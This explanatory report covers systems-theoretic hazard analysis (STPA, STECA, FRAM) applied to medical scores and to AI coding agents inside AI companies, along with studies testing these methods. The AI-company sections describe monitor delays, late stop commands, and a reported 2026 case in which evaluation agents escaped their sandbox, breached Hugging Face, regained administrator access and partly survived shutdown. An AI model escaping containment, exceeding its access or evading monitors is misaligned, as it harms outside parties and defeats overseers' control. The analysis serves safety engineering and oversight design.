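Step three needed little change. In step four, the researchers added scenarios in which a model gains new abilities or behaves differently after retraining, while its safeguards stay the same. STPA can already describe this as a controller with an outdated process model, but the added scenarios are useful because an analyst might otherwise assume that the software won't change after the analysis. *RL-STPA* (2026), a later adaptation for reinforcement learning, goes further by reinterpreting the steps for control policies that a neural network has learned.

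One of the guideline's example tables lists a filter that removes too many data points under "providing" and a filter that captures too many outliers under "not providing", although the filter runs in both cases. A newcomer who copied this table could miss what happens when nobody runs the filter.

The evidence for PHASE is also limited. Its lead author carried out the case studies, with advice from experts and co-authors, and the team tried out the guideline with students and in workshops. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect the results, and suggest that different analysts compare their lists.

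Time may be another obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as too slow for rapid software development and notes that developers often lack the expertise, so it proposes using language models to help. In the image case, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three parts, about a working week in total. That doesn't include the eight interviews and the 15-person workshop that came first.

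### Analysing a score that is already in use

The PHASE guideline teaches the method with a short example based on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The example isn't meant as a full analysis of COMPAS. Its losses include loss of justice and loss of the judge's credibility, but its UCAs are about a judge entering wrong or incomplete information. It has no UCA for the decision that matters most to the defendant, such as "judge imposes a longer sentence because of a score that is too high".

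A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes a prescription-scoring product called NarxCare. It shows doctors a few three-digit scores above charts of the patient's prescriptions. One of these, the Overdose Risk Score, comes from a machine-learning model that only the company, Appriss, fully understands. According to its promotional material, the model may use medical claims, health records, ambulance data and criminal justice data. According to the press report, at least eight states had signed up for this model. The STPA study gives 27, perhaps because the two counts cover different dates or different scores.

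No analysts with access to the model seem to have done a full STPA of a deployed prescription score yet. A state could begin without the company's code by looking for patients whose doctors stopped prescribing soon after a high score appeared. Independent physicians could review a sample of these patients' records without seeing the score, and the state could find out what happened to the patients afterwards. The results would show how often refusals like Ana's occur, and interviews with the doctors could show whether they had misunderstood the score or feared a warning letter.

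## AI coding agents inside the companies that build them

Staff at an AI company can, at least in principle, stop the coding agents they work with, whereas a patient can't switch off a misleading risk score. These agents write and run software on their own, sometimes for a whole day, and some of that software may train or monitor other AI models. If an agent starts doing damage, how much it does depends largely on whether someone notices and stops it in time.

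*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., June 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to this problem. Simon Mylius had applied STPA to advanced AI a year earlier, focusing on protecting intellectual property. The 2026 paper focuses more on loss of control, meaning that staff can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop what AI does to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

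### The control structure of a generic AI company

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a generic company, which they built from published safety policies, risk reports and laws, rather than studying a real one from the inside. They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards. Software monitors the agents, people review the agents' code before it enters the company's codebase, and at least some agents work in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited outside access. They looked for serious risks that remain despite these safeguards.

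The control structure has three controllers above the codebase.

| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an agent; replace its output with a trusted model's response |
| Software engineer | Stop an agent; give it instructions by chat; change its permissions |
| Coding agent | Write code; run commands |

Two controllers can stop the agent, so each may assume the other will. The analysis lists this as one cause of a missing stop command.

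Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 UCAs from these seven control actions and acknowledge that a full analysis would produce more. None of the 22 is about approving the agent's code, although one of the eight hazards is that the company integrates AI output without effective independent checks. A fuller table would include "engineer approves a change when it contains a security flaw", the coding equivalent of a clinician accepting a wrong dose.

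All six losses are the company's own, such as lost revenue, a damaged reputation or loss of control over its codebase. Society has more to lose, but the researchers treat it as a separate, higher-level stakeholder to keep the analysis manageable. If an agent harmed another business, the harm would therefore count only through its effects on the AI company.

### Safeguards that do not match the model

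The researchers use one hazard, H-4, to illustrate the method. It leads to two main constraints:

- **H-4:** The safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works.
- **SC-4a:** The safeguards must always be strong enough for the model's abilities and independence.
- **SC-4b:** If the model outgrows the safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover.

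A third constraint covers recovery after a loss. The company must stop the model, check everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and keep it stopped until new safeguards have passed tests.

SC-4a is hard to check because a company learns what a model can do through tests, which can miss abilities. SC-4b allows for this, but someone still has to notice the mismatch. A more practical constraint might be "company must not let a new model change the codebase until the monitors have passed tests on that model". An inspector could check that from dated test records.

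### A stop command that comes too late

One of the unsafe control actions linked to hazard H-4 is that the oversight team stops an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. Harmful code in a sandbox may not have hurt anyone yet, so stopping the agent an hour later could still be in time. Changing the context to "after the harmful change has reached the codebase" would give designers a clearer deadline.

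The UCA also isn't linked to H-6, the hazard that an agent works faster than the oversight team can detect and respond to problems. The constraints for H-6 suggest another repair. If people can't respond faster, the system can slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

Carlucci and colleagues trace the late stop to four general kinds of loss scenario:

| Cause | What happens |
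|---|---|
| Procedural delay | The team knows it should stop the agent, but the decision process takes too long |
| Missing or delayed feedback | A warning exists but reaches the team late or not at all |
| Too much information | The warning is buried in routine data |
| Earlier spread | Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output when the stop takes effect |

Suppose an analyst on the night shift sees an agent deleting security checks. The analyst wants to stop it but needs permission from the experiment's manager, who is asleep. The feedback is correct and prompt, so a better monitor would not help. A suitable constraint is that the analyst on duty must be able to pause an agent without permission.

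Now suppose the analyst has that authority, but the monitor reads each session only after it ends. According to public documents, human review happens around 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If the agent deletes the checks ten minutes into a six-hour session, the analyst finds out more than six hours after the deletion. The monitor therefore has to examine actions while the agent is working, or the system has to hold risky actions until someone has checked them.

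### How OpenAI learned of a breach by its own agents

A month after the analysis appeared, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, and the agents went outside the test environment to look for answers. The people overseeing them faced a similar problem, although these agents were not writing OpenAI's code.

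According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after it was over. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a more detailed timeline. The table combines that timeline with press accounts of the report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet from the test environment |
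| June | An alert does not stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Staff find unusual activity in a storage service and open a security incident |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
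| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and blocks the evaluation |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. Its staff knew about the breach on 17 July, but their process model was wrong, and they were checking whether OpenAI was a victim. By then, it was too late for a stop command to protect Hugging Face.

The first reports pointed to missing feedback. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, summarised the Reuters findings, including that staff had difficulty watching the tests because OpenAI was running many at once. That would fit the third cause in the list above, too much information.

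Later reports described a different problem. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported the observation in May and the alert in June. Some feedback had therefore reached OpenAI weeks before the breach, but nobody stopped the evaluation. Staff may have misjudged the warnings, lacked the authority to act, or assumed that someone else was responsible. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and a faster monitor would not solve any of them.

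Stopping the agents also took more than one command. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the main model's family by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents using a different model had regained administrator access inside OpenAI with material that earlier agents had left behind. An analysis of such a system therefore needs a UCA for stopping some agents but not others, and a constraint that requires cleaning up what stopped agents leave behind.

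The breach is only weak evidence that STPA can predict accidents. Carlucci and colleagues had listed a late stop in advance, but almost anyone analysing a machine that can be switched off would have done the same. The breach is stronger evidence that H-4 can exist unnoticed, because OpenAI concluded afterwards, from what its models had done, that it needed stronger controls.

### When to pause an agent

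OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses procedural delay because staff no longer need to prove that an agent is dangerous before they act.

The two limits add up to about an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A pause within an hour could have interrupted them, but the hour starts only when a monitor flags something.

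OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement after studying the agents' behaviour in detail, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar problem. Staff can also receive a warning and still not stop anything, as happened with the June alert.

Quicker stops will also interrupt more agents that are working normally, which Carlucci and colleagues list as another unsafe control action. Killing an agent halfway through an operation can corrupt a system, and repeated false alarms can make staff slower to respond to a real one. Pausing only the suspicious agent, in a way that staff can easily reverse, reduces both problems.

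A rough calculation suggests that such pauses need not take much agent time. Carlucci and colleagues cite about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that OpenAI escalated over five months. If each had paused one agent for half an hour, agents would have lost 500 hours in total, or about three hours a day across the whole company. Pausing an entire evaluation every time would take far more agent time.

### Responsibilities without a named owner

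A time limit works only if someone has the authority to act on it. After the breach, OpenAI said it would clarify who decides to pause activities, isolate systems and approve their return. Carlucci and colleagues had already used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to find similar gaps in published policies. In STECA, analysts check an early description of how a system should work for incomplete control loops, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination between controllers.

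AI companies don't publish a single description of this kind, so the researchers compiled one from safety policies, risk reports and laws. They identified 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the rules on what a model may access inside the company
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the quarterly summaries required in California
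- pausing, restricting or replacing a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents gave more detail about technical safeguards, describing access controls, limits on commands, automated code tests and sandboxes, but did not identify who keeps the rules behind them up to date. Reviewers check code changes one at a time, so they may not notice that many small exceptions have together given an agent far more access than anyone intended.

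The researchers also found that a named safety executive could expand deployment by authorising temporary use of a model before its full audit. The documents don't name anyone to pause a model already in use when new evidence makes it look unsafe. The researchers make the broader claim that nobody had matching authority to reduce deployment, but their own table lets the same executive "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

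A company may have such a person without saying so publicly. STECA therefore has a second stage here. The researchers compare each requirement with other evidence, such as investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and classify it as met, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" becomes a request for the company to disclose more. This is a reasonable use of public documents, since a regulator doesn't need to see confidential code to ask who has the authority to pause a model.

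### Everyday work that weakens the safeguards

The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is a way to study how the quality of normal work varies and how small variations combine, even when nothing fails and nobody makes an obviously bad decision. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code with an agent, reviewing the code, monitoring the agent, and setting the company's rules. They found four ways safeguards could weaken.

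In code review, an agent submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. The reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. For example, an agent might say it has simplified a login check, and the reviewer might confirm that the code is simpler without noticing that it now accepts expired passwords.

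Giving the reviewer more time may not prevent this, because even a careful reader starts with the agent's account in mind. The problem therefore differs from the automation bias of a clinician who stops checking after a run of good results. One possible constraint is that the interface must hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has written down what the code does. But physicians who diagnosed first did no better in the trial by Everett and colleagues, so a company should test the change with deliberately flawed code before relying on it.

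In the second pattern, several safeguards weaken together because the same policies affect the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alerts. Over several months, staff add exceptions to the permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same even though agents produce more code. Each decision may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce protection.

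An invented example shows the effect. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes. Together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If each one drifts to 20%, they miss 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, which is eight times as many. If their errors also become correlated, like those of the clinician and the sepsis software, the combined figure could rise to 20%. A manager who looks at each safeguard separately would see only that its miss rate has doubled.

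The other two patterns involve changes in the model and the codebase. When a company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but its monitors are still set up for the old model. As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge new AI-written code by comparing it with older AI-written code, so a consistent mistake can start to look normal.

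If the control structure includes the policy team, STPA could find some of these problems, such as "policy team does not update the alert settings when the company upgrades the model". FRAM is more useful for gradual drift, where it is hard to identify a single unsafe decision.

FRAM is meant for studying work as people really do it, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should be done, so none of the patterns comes from watching people at work. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent may respond differently to the same request. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem.

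### Prompts for each part of the control loop

A team that applies STPA to its own AI system also has to think of AI-specific causes in step four. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts covering the controller's decision-making, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors that provide feedback, the actuators that carry out commands, and delays. The AI system can be in different parts of the loop, since it may control something else while people control it.

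The table applies this structure to the late stop command. The questions are illustrations, not the framework's own wording.

| Part of the loop | Question about the late stop |
|---|---|
| Controller's decisions | Does the team need more proof than it can get in time? |
| Process model | Does the team still think the agent works as slowly as last year's model? |
| Sensors | Does the monitor cover test runs as well as everyday coding? |
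| Actuators | Does the stop command reach every copy of the agent? |
| Controlled process | Does damage continue after the agent stops? |
| Delays | How much can the agent do between a warning and a stop? |

The questions about sensors and actuators would both have been useful at OpenAI. Monitoring there had focused on internal coding, and one version of the model kept running after the main shutdown.

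The framework's worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Barrett and colleagues define the system's boundary, losses and hazards, draw its control structure, and work through scenarios for the controller, actuator, controlled process and sensor. The example shows how to use the prompts in an organisation very different from a software company. Testing whether the prompts help would require comparing the causes that analysts find with and without them.

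Barrett and colleagues limit the framework to a simple control loop in a system that is already operating. They do not fully cover systems with several AI agents, AI that changes its own training, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. These are large gaps for an AI company. For example, the agents in the Hugging Face breach shared information across separate tests, so an analyst who examined one agent at a time could have missed how they helped each other.

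### Whether STPA can handle a strategic agent

Some people doubt that safety engineering can deal with highly capable AI at all. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) starts from the need to draw a boundary around the system. Designers overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, and have to deal with risks they can't control if they draw it too widely. They also normally limit their safety claims to certain operating conditions and intended use.

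Long argues that it is unclear how to apply such methods to advanced AI, or whether they work, because engineers immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that tries to explain what agents are and how they pursue goals. The argument is about safety assurance in general, but it raises two difficulties for STPA.

In STPA, analysts draw the control structure before they look for unsafe actions, but an AI agent trying to finish a task might add connections to that structure, which a worn brake valve wouldn't do. OpenAI's agents turned a storage service into a message board and used indirect routes to reach other companies' systems. A diagram of the intended test would not have shown these connections. Carlucci and colleagues also drew the boundary of their analysis at the edge of the company, which the agents crossed.

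The other difficulty is that a strategic agent may work against the constraints identified through STPA to keep a process under control. Engineers can expect a valve to behave tomorrow much as it did in today's test, but an agent that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over. Two safeguards that rarely fail together by chance may also offer less protection against an agent that searches for an action both miss.

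However, STPA does not require the controlled process to cooperate. "Agent runs commands outside its task" is an unsafe control action whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or had a plan of its own. The loss scenarios in the 2026 analysis include false feedback and an agent that works around a restriction. An analyst can therefore describe the danger without determining whether the agent intended it, though finding a constraint that works is harder.

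The researchers claim less for their methods than this objection might suggest. Carlucci and colleagues present theirs as an addition to tests of the model itself. They accept that deliberate action against the safeguards would violate one of FRAM's assumptions, but note that none of their four patterns requires such action. Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, or to decide whether companies should build more capable systems. They leave open whether their framework would work for AI with human-level or greater general ability, and note that there can be no evidence on this yet.

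For present agents, engineers can treat the boundary as something they have to build and test. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, and is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses. Test results can then support the constraint "the agent can't reach outside systems", but they are convincing only if the testers are at least as good as the agent at finding weaknesses. Long's objection is strongest once an agent is better at this than any tester, because analysts can still use STPA to list the hazard, but nobody can be confident that the constraint holds.

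### What public documents leave open

Carlucci and colleagues worried that public information would be too limited for the analysis, but they found enough to draw a plausible control structure and identify hazards. They could not confirm that any hazard exists in a particular company. They also declined to rank the hazards, because that would require incident records and other data that companies don't publish. Another team using the same documents might draw a different control structure.

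A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios. The researchers reviewed them, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers warn that this process may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. The grouping also made the scenarios more like the bare factors that the *Handbook* warns against.

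The paper concludes that all three methods produced findings that tests of a model alone would not have revealed. That is plausible, since testing a model can't show who has the authority to pause it. But the companies had already published some of the problems, including the 30-minute review delay and gaps in monitoring. The analysis connected these problems to hazards and to each other.

An outsider would need figures collected over time to learn whether safeguards are weakening. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Because some of this data could help an attacker, they recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an independent auditor. The auditor could also measure late stops directly by having a harmless test agent break a rule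 at an unannounced time and recording how long staff take to notice it and then to stop it.

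## Tests of whether STPA finds the right hazards

An STPA is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to compare it with. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have still tried to test it by measuring *reliability*, meaning whether a method gives the same results when the same person or someone else repeats the analysis, and *validity*, meaning whether the results are right.

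Few studies have tested whether STPA finds the right hazards, and those are recent. Salmon, Read and colleagues report in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that critics challenged the discipline in 1999 to prove that its methods work, and that two decades later researchers had done little to answer this challenge for methods that examine whole systems.

### How researchers score an analysis

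The main tests use signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements. Researchers need a list of possible risks and a benchmark, usually an expert analysis, that determines which of them count as real. Each possible risk then falls into one of four groups:

- **Hit (H):** both the analyst and the benchmark include it.
- **Miss (M):** only the benchmark includes it.
- **False alarm (FA):** only the analyst includes it.
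- **Correct rejection (CR):** neither includes it.

The hit rate is H / (H + M), the share of real risks that the analyst found. The false alarm rate is FA / (FA + CR), the share of the other entries that the analyst wrongly listed. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four numbers:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The agreement score is 1 when the analyst and the benchmark agree completely, 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and −1 when they disagree about everything.

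Suppose there are 100 possible risks, and experts consider 20 of them real. One analyst writes a short list and another a long one.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 25 | 60 |
| Hits | 15 | 19 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 41 |
| Correct rejections | 70 | 39 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 12.5% | 51% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.36 |

For the short list, the coefficient is

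(15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 1,000 / 1,732 = 0.58

The long list contains nearly every real risk but has the lower MCC, because most of its entries are false alarms. A safety team might still prefer it, because a missed risk could lead to a death, while a false alarm only takes up some time in a review meeting. The MCC gives both errors equal weight.

The MCC also depends on how many possible risks the researchers start with. If they added 900 far-fetched risks that nobody would list, the short list's MCC would rise from 0.58 to 0.66, although the analyst had done nothing differently. Comparing MCCs from different studies is therefore risky.

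### STPA against other systems methods

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods that examine whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. EAST-BL examines what happens when links in a network of people and tasks break. Net-HARMS identifies risks in individual tasks and new risks that emerge when those risks combine. Three groups of participants applied the methods twice. The researchers checked whether participants got the same results both times and how well the results matched a reference analysis.

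STPA identified the most risks. But reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The same team later called a coefficient of 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. A method can find the most risks without agreeing best with the benchmark, as the long list in the example above shows.

STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), which covers tasks such as lifting and carrying that can injure a worker. Four analysts studied the same hypothetical workplace, each with a different method: STPA, EAST-BL, Net-HARMS or FRAM. STPA had the highest hit rate, the highest MCC and the second-lowest false alarm rate. McCormack and colleagues recommend it as the most suitable of the four for practitioners.

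The two results are compatible. With one analyst per method, nobody can tell whether STPA was the best method or the person using it was the best analyst. If the methods were equally good and only the analysts differed, STPA would still come first one time in four. A method can also come first with a moderate score if the others do worse. The 2022 study found no significant difference, but that doesn't prove the methods are equally good, since a small study can miss a real difference. A better experiment would have many analysts use every method, on different systems and in different orders.

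### What an expert benchmark can prove

All these scores are calculated as if the experts' list were correct and complete. Dallat, Salmon and Goode examined that assumption in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. They compared participants' Net-HARMS results with a benchmark analysis that two of the researchers had written and other experts had reviewed. Individual participants did poorly, but experts who examined their false alarms found that some might be credible risks missing from the benchmark.

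A low hit rate shows that the analyst missed risks the experts knew about. A high false alarm rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the analyst invented risks or that the experts overlooked them. Researchers can't use an expert list to test whether a method finds dangers that experts don't foresee, although finding those is one of the main reasons to use STPA. They need a benchmark from outside the analysis, such as the 126 problems that staff at the Würzburg radiotherapy clinic reported in the first year after their analysis.

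Dallat and colleagues also found that validity improved significantly when they pooled the participants' lists. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each analyst independently finds 40% of the real risks. The chance that five analysts all miss a particular one is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.08

so together they find 92%. But false alarms accumulate too. If each analyst wrongly lists 10% of the other entries, the pooled list contains 41% of them. Correlated errors would also reduce the benefit, since five engineers from the same department, working from the same control structure, may all overlook the same thing.

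### How far investigators agree when they use CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) also builds on STAMP, but investigators use it after an accident to identify which controls were inadequate. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) asked 30 people with jobs related to human factors or safety to analyse the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. They used CAST and two other methods. With AcciMap, they sorted causes by level of the system and drew links between them. With AcciNet, they assigned causes to tasks and classified them. They repeated all three analyses four weeks later.

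The table gives the MCC for each comparison. The figures for different people come from ten of the more experienced participants.

| | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Different people (median) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Different people using CAST agreed significantly more than people using the other methods. However, CAST participants had the easiest task, because they sorted only 17 causes, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet, and did not have to draw links. Each figure in the bottom row is based on 90 comparisons, but these came from only ten people and counted every pair in both directions, so they provide less independent evidence than 90 separate comparisons would.

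Even CAST fell short of the 80% hit rate the researchers considered acceptable, with a median of 57% when different people used it. Participants were fairly consistent in deciding which control or feedback channel a cause belonged to, but less so in classifying what had gone wrong there. The researchers suggest that a taxonomy designed for engineering may not suit social systems.

The paper's abstract calls the participants "expert analysts", but only two of the 30 rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the study. They had six hours of training covering all three methods, then an hour for each analysis. Specialists with more time might agree more. But the researchers also gave everyone a list of causes and a finished control structure, which analysts have to draw themselves in an ordinary STPA. The researchers write that agreement would have been lower if participants had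 drawn their own.

Agreement doesn't show that the investigators were right, either. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, an earlier study of the same three methods, found only a weak to moderate correlation between participants' results and an expert analysis. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Two analysts using STAMP-based analysis had 65% of their causes in common, against 38% for AcciMap, but the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. So people using the same method can agree fairly well with each other while finding mostly different causes from people using another method.

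An organisation can reduce its dependence on one analyst by having two people draw the control structure separately and compare their diagrams before either looks for unsafe control actions. They can settle a disagreement about who controls whom in a conversation at that stage, but the team may have to redo hundreds of entries if the disagreement is found only at the end.

### Comparisons with older hazard methods

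Most engineers don't know EAST-BL, Net-HARMS or AcciMap, and are more likely to choose between STPA and an older method such as FMEA. The *STPA Handbook* claims that STPA finds more causal scenarios than traditional methods and takes less time and fewer resources. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the handbook, have a stake in the method, so independent comparisons are needed to test this claim.

*Systems thinking applied to automation and workplace safety* (Peper, 2017) compared STPA with the industry's standard method on a semi-automated manufacturing process at an aerospace company. Peper judged both methods on effectiveness and efficiency and concluded that STPA was better suited to modern manufacturing. Using a real process strengthens the comparison, but the result depends on the chosen criteria, and an analyst who applies two methods to the same process inevitably carries knowledge from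 one analysis into the other.

A comparison that counts the scenarios each method finds also has to show how many both methods found. Suppose STPA finds 60 scenarios and FMEA finds 40, with 25 in common. STPA found 35 that FMEA missed, but a company that replaced FMEA with STPA would lose 15, perhaps including a worn valve or a broken sensor. The company should review those 15 before it drops FMEA.

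### Too many entries and too many hours

Critics often say that an STPA grows too fast to finish. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 UCAs, four for each control action, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each UCA. The growth in their example is proportional to the number of control actions, although they call it potentially exponential. Each control action adds at most 16 scenarios, so doubling the number of control actions doubles the maximum number of scenarios.

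Real analyses can be larger. The hospital analysis of Radixact Synchrony had 595 scenarios for 21 control actions, or about 28 per action. The estimate of 200 to 250 person-hours for a similar project comes to 20 to 25 minutes per scenario, including the earlier steps. That total is a reasonable amount of work for a radiotherapy machine, but a lot for a small software team that changes its product every week.

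The context of a UCA includes only the conditions that matter, so analysts don't have to consider every combination of conditions, which would make the analysis grow exponentially. For example, "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" covers every such takeoff, whatever the cabin temperature or the number of passengers. Kopeikin's method similarly groups combinations of actions by several controllers. These shortcuts make the work manageable, but analysts still have to recognise which conditions matter.

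The time required also affects who uses the method. Salmon and colleagues write that systems methods are often difficult and slow to apply, and that many practitioners keep using older ones. Neville Stanton, a co-author, disagrees that this gap between available methods and practice has to exist, and describes teaching healthcare investigators AcciMap and a related method within a day. A day may be enough to start using a method, but the CAST study suggests that it isn't enough to make people's results agree.

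Because STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, hit rates in these tests count every risk equally. An analyst who finds nine minor risks and misses a fatal one scores 90%. Researchers could correct for this without estimating probabilities by weighting each risk according to how stakeholders rank the loss it leads to.

### Surprises that no list foresees

Listing more hazards doesn't help with a situation that nobody imagined. In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that STPA relies too much on engineers identifying dangerous actions and constraints at the design stage. AI components can change their behaviour in use, and people and software can interpret the situation differently. Harel proposes an extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), in which the system also checks during operation whether its parts still agree about the situation.

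One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit restarted in navigation mode, with its own position instead of the target's. The GPS worked as designed, but its mode no longer suited the task.

In STPD, designers define a limited number of operational scenarios (situations the system is meant to operate in, not loss scenarios), such as "directing an air strike", and the modes each part may be in during them. The software keeps a shared record of the current scenario for all parts. If a part is in the wrong mode, the software suspends normal operation until the parts' modes are consistent again. If it can't determine which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode that permits only cautious actions. At Kandahar, this check could have blocked the coordinates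 even if no one had anticipated battery changes.

An STPA analyst could have listed this danger as "soldier sends coordinates when the GPS unit is showing its own position". A constraint that the unit must label whose position it shows would then have covered battery changes too. STPD is more useful when no analyst has written such an entry, but designers still have to foresee the scenarios and find a safe mode for each. Suspending operation may be safe for an air strike that hasn't begun, but it would be dangerous for a drone on a collision course, which has to turn even if the pilot and the software disagree.

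Harel acknowledges that STPD makes the analysis considerably more complex, that keeping all parts synchronised can cause delays, and that the method can't fix software bugs or faulty sensors. STPD still needs a formal definition and tests on real systems. It uses STPA to analyse control actions, so a team that adopted it would need more time than the hours given above.

### Language models that draft the analysis

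Language models could reduce those hours by writing the first draft, but early results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), a model suggested UCAs and causes for a simple water heater, and two analysts with STPA experience judged the answers. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that fewer than half were correct. They also report that *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found ChatGPT's results unreliable without human intervention.

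Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since far surpassed, on the *Handbook*'s wheel-brake example. They gave it a picture of the control structure, a list of losses and hazards, and some sample entries, then asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
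| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The near-perfect score for loss scenarios is surprising, because people find that step the hardest. The score looks much weaker because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, and the judges marked all 22 as correct and useful. One was about a satellite's communications, which have nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The researchers' list of hazards included some that the *Handbook* uses to illustrate other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect data and a nuclear plant that releases dangerous materials.

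Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these entries because a loss scenario can link directly to a hazard, without an unsafe control action. It can, but the scenario must still be about the system under analysis, and their own definition of "incorrect" includes outputs that do not pertain to it. If the 22 entries are not counted as correct, the score falls from 98% to 54%. The researchers had supplied the irrelevant hazards, so the errors were not solely the model's.

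The 78% for UCAs is the share of the model's entries that were right. The experiment did not measure how many UCAs the model missed, so this figure is also not a hit rate. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen the example in training. One of its UCAs, in which Autobrake brakes during the takeoff roll, is almost identical to one in the *Handbook*.

A smaller test did have a benchmark, the links between hazards and losses in five *Handbook* examples. The model had to decide which of 75 possible links were real. It found every link in the *Handbook* but added others. For the radiotherapy example, the published percentages imply 4 hits, no misses, 4 false alarms and 8 correct rejections, which gives a hit rate of 100%, a false alarm rate of 33% and an MCC of 0.58. The *Handbook* had at least one questionable omission, because it did not link unnecessary radiation exposure of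 someone other than the patient to physical injury. As in the Net-HARMS study, some of the apparent false alarms were gaps in the benchmark.

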